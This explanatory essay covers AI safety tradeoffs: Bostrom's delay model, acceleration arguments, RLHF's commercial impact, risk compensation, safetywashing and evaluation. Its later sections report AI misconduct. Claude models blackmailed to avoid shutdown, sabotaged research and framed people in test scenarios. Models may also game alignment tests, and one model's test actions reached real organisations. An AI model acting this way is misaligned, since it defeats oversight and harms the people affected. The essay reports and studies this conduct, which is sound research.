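The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the model leaves out future generations, and that it counts how long and how well people live while mostly ignoring what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom doesn't discuss.

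Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't endorse this way of valuing lives all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means that anyone who quotes the 97 percent as a risk worth taking also has to accept that future people don't count.

Giving future people even a little weight makes the best delay much longer. One reader assumed that people would be willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example where safety research removes 30 percent of the remaining risk each year, this assumption extends the best delay from 3.2 years to about 10 and reduces the risk at launch from 6.4 percent to 0.6 percent.

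Another reader noticed a problem with averaging. Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Suppose a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, so under the model this is better than the 40 years people have now. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that adding up years of life misses something important about killing people.

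Several readers also complained that Bostrom compares superintelligence with a world in which people go on dying as they do now. He considers the possibility that other medical research greatly slows ageing, and finds that people could then reasonably wait longer, but he never estimates how likely such treatments are. If there were a good chance of them within the next 20 years, a delay would harm young people much less than the model implies.

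### If AI replaces us

In January 2026, Matthew Barnett, cofounder of the work-automation company Mechanize, made a case for acceleration that considers the distant future. He argues that Bostrom's astronomical numbers don't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist, and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. In his view, extinction by AI would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people alive today, but AI would then take humanity's place.

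If so, we should compare the lives AI might take with the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point. Bostrom's model supports both judgements. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the first delay produces a net gain of about 110 years of life per person, and the second a net loss of nearly 230.

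But the existential risks Bostrom had in mind in 2003 included a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing, or that value nothing worth having, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Barnett considers this possibility and rejects it because he sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally.

Even if Barnett is right that machines can matter, an AI civilisation could still turn out badly. His argument raises F, the value of failure. In the running example, F is 0 and each percentage point of risk is worth 1. If AI successors are equally likely to do as well as humanity or to have a worthless future, F is 50 and each point is worth 0.5, which halves the value of safety work. Barnett would have to be almost certain that the successors' civilisation would be as good as ours to make the distant future irrelevant.

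His second argument is harder to answer. People can't predict the effects of a housing policy 20 years ahead, so he doubts that anyone can predict what delaying AI would do over billions of years. A delay might only postpone the transition to a world run by AI, and postponing it doesn't help unless it also goes better. Christiano made the same complaint about progress.

The main question is therefore whether a delay would reduce the risk, and Barnett thinks it would reduce it very little. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low anyway, and that technologies become safer through use, as planes, lifts and anaesthesia did. But people can learn from a failure only if someone survives it, so this process could not correct an AI failure that caused extinction.

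One reader replied that learning from use is an argument for gradual change, since people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. Another suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett answered that medicine also needs factories, supply chains and much other work, so general-purpose AI would do far more for health. He added that its usefulness makes it dangerous. If he is right, it will be hard to get the benefits early while delaying the dangers.

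### How long is a six-week delay?

An action rarely changes the arrival of advanced AI by as much as it seems to. In a 2023 online debate, one participant guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the whole timetable forward by only half a year, because growth in computing power and investment also takes time. He thought that a year close to the danger was worth more than an earlier one, since researchers would have better systems to study and people would take the risk more seriously. If it was worth twice as much, losing a year early on and getting half a year back later would break even. (The same discount applies when safety research speeds AI up as a side effect.)

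Delays are getting shorter too. On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off training its next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

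A six-week delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because other companies keep going while Anthropic waits.

The loss from a delay depends on how long the world actually waits for superintelligence. At a 20 percent risk in Bostrom's basic model, people would lose 3.1 years each if superintelligence were postponed by six weeks, so the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.22 percentage points to make up for the loss. If Anthropic's delay postponed it by only a week, for example, the loss would be about half a year per person, and a cut of 0.04 points would be enough.

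A six-week delay at Anthropic therefore probably delays cures by less than six weeks, and gives the world less than six more weeks to prepare. But the company still gets six more weeks to work on its own security and alignment. If that work makes theft or a misaligned model less likely, it can reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

A short delay can postpone superintelligence by more than its own length if the company repeats it with each new model. Anthropic has also promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group for which Lifland writes. In the model, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days, and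 a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei proposes for the industry, postpones it by 126 days. The delays are no longer than this because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

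Amodei had argued in September that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 20 percent, a delay of that length is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by two to four percentage points, so even people who care only about those now alive should want it if Amodei is right. They should be less willing to accept the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. At the same starting risk, a delay of more than about nine years would do them more harm than good even if it removed the risk entirely, though the limit would be longer with realistic death rates. Someone who wants to wait decades needs to believe the risk is much higher, or to care about people who haven't been born yet.

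## Who gets the credit when safety research also makes AI more useful?

Safety researchers can unintentionally speed up AI development, because people will pay more for a model that does what they ask. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about catastrophe developed it, and companies then used it to build chatbots. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) calls RLHF the main method for aligning language models with human preferences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that companies would want it even if they had no fear of catastrophe, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people.

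### How RLHF works

A language model fresh from its first training simply continues a text, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. RLHF usually turns it into an assistant in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score.
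4. The language model answers many more requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with this formula:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score far more answers than people would have time to read. The last step usually penalises the AI model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may find strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

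*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's existing behaviours more or less likely but doesn't add new abilities. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could therefore still fulfil them if someone found the right trigger. On that view, RLHF made language models much more useful to customers while adding little to their abilities.

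### From safety project to product

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a system's actions and train it to do what they judged good. He expected this method to have problems, since people struggle to judge consequences and a system might behave well only until it could overpower them. Most researchers he talked to took little interest in these problems because they thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on the problems.

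In the first experiments, AI learned simple behaviours in simulated worlds. Irving then led a team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano's team made the method nearly ready for use in products, and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. According to *What just happened?*, it also drew on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, had described it as an alignment project because a model that looks things up might be more honest. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, on Sparrow, the company's early chatbot. He had doubted the method would work, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

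### How much of ChatGPT's success was RLHF?

In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, others would have had more reason to develop it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

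Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

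Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had improved the underlying model since GPT-3, trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so he expected something to surprise them soon, no later than the release of GPT-4.

The best evidence would be a comparison of two models that differed only in RLHF. Two OpenAI models came close: text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. However, OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods at the same time. Average quality is also a poor guide to how often a model produces something terrible, which can matter more to a company deciding whether to release it.

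Microsoft's Bing Chat, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile and unhinged answers in February 2023. Habryka took it as an example of what companies could build without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained the model badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

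*What just happened?* supports Habryka's view and adds a result from OpenAI, whose reviewers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The essay says the larger model had already been trained on good examples, but the OpenAI sentence it quotes mentions only GPT-3. If the larger model had no such training, the smaller model's advantage includes the effect of the examples as well as RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also suspected that training had fitted the smaller model too closely to the reviewers' tastes.

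These comparisons suggest that RLHF did more to prevent embarrassing answers than to improve typical ones. Preventing those answers could still have determined when a company was willing to launch a chatbot.

It is harder to say who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI. Anthropic and DeepMind had their own RLHF projects, but many of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI, as did Irving, who led DeepMind's work on Sparrow. If one safety researcher hadn't done the work, another might have, so safety researchers may have made a large difference as a group even if each made little difference individually.

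### Do the shares add up?

Christiano also objected that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to every factor that mattered, the shares would add up to far more than 100 percent of the variation in AI investment. He argued that OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's decisions and GPT-3 itself had mattered too.

Habryka tried to show that his estimate left room for other influences on investment. He put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year and guessed that it could vary by half depending on the year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to the success of particular products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

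Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have increased it by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI and that more companies would join the race. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or four to eight weeks. Christiano's figure of a few days covers only his own contribution, so it isn't directly comparable.

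Requiring shares to add up to 100 percent is a good test for double counting, but counterfactual effects don't have to add up to 100 percent, as with the cure that depended on both AI and safety work. Christiano later pointed out that effects measured in dollars don't have to add up either. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because variances add and 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT could therefore be right by itself. It would be double counting to credit the same $10 billion to RLHF, GPT-3 and Microsoft, then report $30 billion of extra investment.

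### Valuable for safety, inevitable for capabilities

Habryka's second complaint was that Christiano was now saying others would have developed RLHF anyway, while in arguments over the previous two years people had defended working on it by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. Safety researchers deserve both credit for RLHF's safety benefits and blame for speeding AI up if nobody else would have developed it, but neither if others would have developed it at the same time.

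Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it sooner was still worthwhile. These claims are consistent as long as he assumes the same delay in RLHF's development when estimating both the safety benefit and how much sooner chatbots arrive. Suppose safety researchers finish RLHF in 2019, companies would otherwise have finished it in 2022, and no model is good enough to sell as a chatbot before 2022. The researchers gain three years to study the method's weaknesses without bringing chatbots forward. If models are good enough by 2021, the same head start brings chatbots forward by a year.

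But Christiano accepted that the early start had helped less than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. People could have worked on something else while they waited for better models. He still thought the early work had taught researchers how to put alignment ideas into practice.

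### Did safety research speed AI up?

By 2026 the argument had moved beyond RLHF. *What just happened?* describes how Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, arguing in part that safety researchers needed models strong enough to discuss human values. He then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Irving took the case for larger models to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020. He later wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would be larger, but was uneasy with the argument.

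This history is good evidence that people concerned about safety played leading roles, but it doesn't measure how much longer AI would have taken without them. Some of the most important steps had nothing to do with safety. Christiano noted that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that Alec Radford at OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model without any connection to alignment.

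Some researchers also argued that faster progress was safer. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that this argument can justify almost anything. One person speeds up algorithms because they expect chips to limit progress, another encourages investment because they expect algorithms to limit it, and eventually nothing is left to slow AI down. The essay calls for a higher standard for arguments that advancing capabilities helps alignment, partly because the harm comes later and is easy to miss.

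Researchers who withhold their ideas get little credit. In a reply to the essay, a member of one group recalled discussing in early 2023 how to improve language models by giving them space to write out their thinking. The group didn't publish the idea and later struggled to raise money and keep staff. Withholding it may have delayed AI very little, since other researchers developed similar methods. If others would have published an idea anyway, publishing it does less harm and withholding it does less good.

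### Four entries in the account

A full account of research like RLHF should cover its effects on risk, on the quality of AI's benefits, and on when the benefits and dangers arrive. The figures below are invented to show the calculation. As in the running example, each percentage point of risk is worth 1.

| Entry | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduced | Better safety methods raise the chance of success by 0.3 points | +0.30 |
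| Benefits improved | Assistants are more useful than companies would otherwise have made them | +0.05 |
| Benefits brought forward | Cures arrive a few weeks sooner | +0.10 |
| Dangers brought forward | Having less time to prepare lowers the chance of success by 0.2 points | −0.20 |
| Total | | +0.25 |

The total becomes negative if the lost time lowers the chance of success by 0.5 points instead of 0.2. The last two entries come from the same acceleration, so someone who claims credit for earlier cures must also accept responsibility for earlier dangers. The account leaves out most of ChatGPT's value to its users because companies would eventually have built something like it.

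The first entry must also include any risks that the research increases. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that methods for controlling AI's behaviour in fine detail can help malicious people use it to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this danger, and that researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without providing such precise control.

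### Climbing higher before a fall

Safety research could do harm even if it never speeds AI up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI, if four premises hold:

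- AI will eventually fail badly, for example by killing at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve. Even if safety kept up on average, one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe. They think efforts to limit the damage after a failure face the same problems.

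The argument can work even if the first premise is uncertain. Suppose that without safety work, AI is sure to fail early and cause 10 units of harm. With safety work, it either fails later and causes 100 units or never fails. Leaving aside AI's benefits, safety work is worthwhile only if the chance of the later failure is below 10 percent. If the later failure would cause only 20 units of harm, the chance just has to be below 50 percent.

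But this comparison assumes that an early failure prevents a later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously still save the village. They reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way these attacks are, and that destroying the village might lead the town to improve its security. That reply assumes that later safety measures do good, which is awkward in an argument against safety measures.

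Readers of Cappelen and colleagues raised two other objections. First, developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods, so safety research may not make AI much more powerful than it would otherwise become. Second, some of the best-known safety advocates want to pause AI, which would limit how powerful it becomes. The argument is therefore mainly a problem for technical work that gives companies the confidence or money to continue.

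### When developers use safety to take more risk

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) considers a developer who can choose how far to go. Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and an AI company may respond to RLHF by releasing a more capable model. In Trammell's model, other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses a level of capability C:

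Chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

Developer's expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here k is how much the developer prefers life without advanced AI to a catastrophe. The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, or no advanced AI if S is less than k. The table shows the results for k = 10.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C stayed at 10 | Developer's expected value |
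|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% | 12.1 |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% | 18.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 90% | 40.7 |

More safety work makes the developer better off but humanity less likely to survive. The developer is right, by its own standards, to accept the risk for the extra capability, but the trade may not be worth it for everyone else. If life without advanced AI is worth 100 to humanity, for example because of future generations, raising S from 10 to 20 reduces humanity's expected value from 100 to 67.

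The result also depends on useful capability having no limit. If C can't go above 30, raising S from 40 to 100 increases the chance of survival from 47 to 74 percent. Trammell gives the example of flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than today. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

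Studies have found strong evidence that racing drivers respond to added safety by taking more risk, but many studies in other fields have found little or no such effect. Trammell expects that people will usually offset only part of a safety improvement, and doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

One reader replied that AI developers weren't holding back much for safety, so they had little caution to give up. Trammell agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more dangerous. It may be changing now, since Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve alignment. Research that made alignment quicker could shorten the next delay, and some of the value of that research would then come from getting AI earlier instead of from lower risk.

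Trammell suggests safety work that greatly reduces the risk from systems companies will release anyway, but does less for the more dangerous systems they are holding back. Tests that reveal unexpected dangers can also help, because they give developers a reason to be more careful.

When several companies are developing AI, it also matters which of them adopt the research. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safety measures and slow down, leaving reckless ones in the lead. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, wants researchers to develop safety techniques so effective that they become a competitive advantage, arguing that we are only as safe as the least safe model. RLHF spread through the industry largely because it gave companies such an advantage. But the more a technique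 helps companies compete, the sooner they would probably have developed it themselves, and the less of its value safety researchers can claim.

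## Can safety progress be measured apart from capability progress?

AI companies usually report progress on safety as better scores on tests of, for example, how often a model tells the truth or refuses a dangerous request. If a score rises whenever models get more capable, a company can't credit the rise to its safety work. This is partly why reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to value, since people prefer answers from models that try to be helpful and from models that know more.

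In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They think this can happen without any intent to mislead, because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

To find out which safety tests rise with capability, Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models in four steps:

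1. They collected each model's scores on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They combined the twelve results into one capability score per model.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.
4. They did the same with the computing power used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26.

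The capability score is a weighted sum:

Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most (the first principal component). This sum captured 70.8 percent of the variation in results on the twelve tests, because models that do well on one usually do well on the others.

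A correlation of 100 percent means that a safety test ranks the models in the same order as capability does, 0 percent means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher means safer, and counted correlations below 40 percent as low. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so a safety test with a similar figure behaves much like another capability test.

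| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
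| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
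| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. The ethics results show how much the choice of test matters. More capable models were better at recognising what was right, but they did not behave better in text games and were more likely to flatter the user.

An improvement is easier to credit to deliberate work when the problem usually gets worse as models become more capable. If a company's new model is more capable than the last but less sycophantic, the company probably worked to reduce sycophancy. A higher score on TruthfulQA could come from a larger model alone.

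Two measures of the same property can also give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

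A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but reports 95 percent confidence is slightly overconfident, and scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. The second model gets a much better (lower) score because it is more accurate, even though its calibration is worse. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a 20.1 percent correlation.

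BBQ tests models for social bias using two kinds of passages. Some don't say who did something, so a biased model may guess from stereotypes. Others, included for comparison, do say, and a model can answer questions about them just by reading well. Scores on this second kind had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

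### What the correlations leave out

We can't tell from a correlation how much safety work contributed. If safety training added ten points to every model's score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. Safety work could also cause a high correlation if the companies that can afford the largest models also spend the most on making them safe. Comparing scores with training compute doesn't rule this out, because the same companies buy the most compute.

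Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, and a test that assigned scores at random would have one. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the 28.5 percent for CrowS-Pairs is compatible with a true correlation from about −14 to 62 percent.

The models are also old. They include Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which came out in 2024, and correlations can change from one generation to the next. For example, ANLI consists of questions that people chose because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent. They recommend rechecking safety tests whenever training methods change.

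The conclusion in "Safetywashing" that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes further than the paper's results. Its two alignment tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure how much an AI judge or the public likes a model's answers. Neither could reveal that a model would sabotage its developers if it got the chance. GPQA is also an odd test of safety. Researchers studying how to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisors use GPQA questions to test whether a non-expert can reach the right answer with help. How well a model answers the questions by itself naturally depends on its capability.

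The paper's practical advice is more convincing. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, since working on a problem that larger models would soon solve anyway only brings the solution earlier.

Subtracting the capability trend from a safety score can give safety work too little credit, though. For example, an old model might score 50 on a safety test without safety training and 60 with it, while a new model scores 70 without it and 82 with it. Safety training adds 12 points to the new model, but subtracting the trend credits it with only 2, because the published score rises by 22 points, from 60 to 82, and the models would have improved by 20 without any safety training. The 2 points are only the increase over the 10 points that training added to the old model. Calculating the 12 requires testing the new model before its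 safety training.

### Training the same model with and without

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind made at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Every copy started as the same model, so a general rise in capability between generations can't explain the differences.

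| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with AI reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
| AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| Same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 examples of AI doing the right thing in dilemmas much like those in the test, but training on it helped surprisingly little. For the second, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about openness, rules and human authority while it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. These examples explained why the AI wouldn't misbehave, and the rate of misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

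In the advice dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. These conversations were unlike the test, where the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Training on them still worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas that resembled the test, with one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues then left out one data preparation step at a time. Most of the benefit came from the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

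The two best methods look equally good on the three scenarios alone, but they differed in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Anthropic had already seen the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

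Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving well. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Later training could have undone such gains, so they put four versions of a smaller model through further reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

The same design can isolate a single stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, and the difference must have come from the earlier stage.

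These experiments measure what a kind of training adds to a model, which is different from what safety researchers add to the world. Commercial reasons might have led a company to stop its product from blackmailing people even without safety researchers, so estimating their contribution still requires a baseline. The results also aren't fully separate from capability. Claude wrote and rewrote the training examples, so a more capable Claude might produce better safety training. A model might also misbehave less because the training has made it worse at everything, so researchers need to test its general abilities too, as Anthropic did when AI agents developed its training methods.

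A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests. METR (2026) similarly warned that the results of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 could be weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 can't have read about the blackmail scenario, because their initial training ended before Anthropic published it. But Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI often does in fiction. If so, the original 22 percent may be a poor guide to what it would have done in a real office.

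It can be hard to tell whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it knows it is being tested, as a recent incident shows. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models knowing they were in a test. Safety work deserves credit for the improvement only if better training caused it.

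### When models are too weak to do much harm

A low level of risk is as hard to attribute to safety work as a high test score is. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The company gave several kinds of reasons. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any misalignment that remained.

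In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

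A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly for the similar reason that the model's capabilities were limited. The risk seems to have gone up since then. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A more capable model can be better behaved than the last one and still be more dangerous, so the higher rating isn't evidence that Anthropic's alignment training got worse.

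A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose that a model able to cause a catastrophe would do so 10 percent of the time without safety work, and that safety work either halves this risk or does nothing. An observer initially thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, then sees no catastrophe. As in the running example, each percentage point of risk is worth 1.

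| | Limited model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe | 1% | 100% |
| Risk without safety work | 0.1% | 10% |
| Risk if safety work halves it | 0.05% | 5% |
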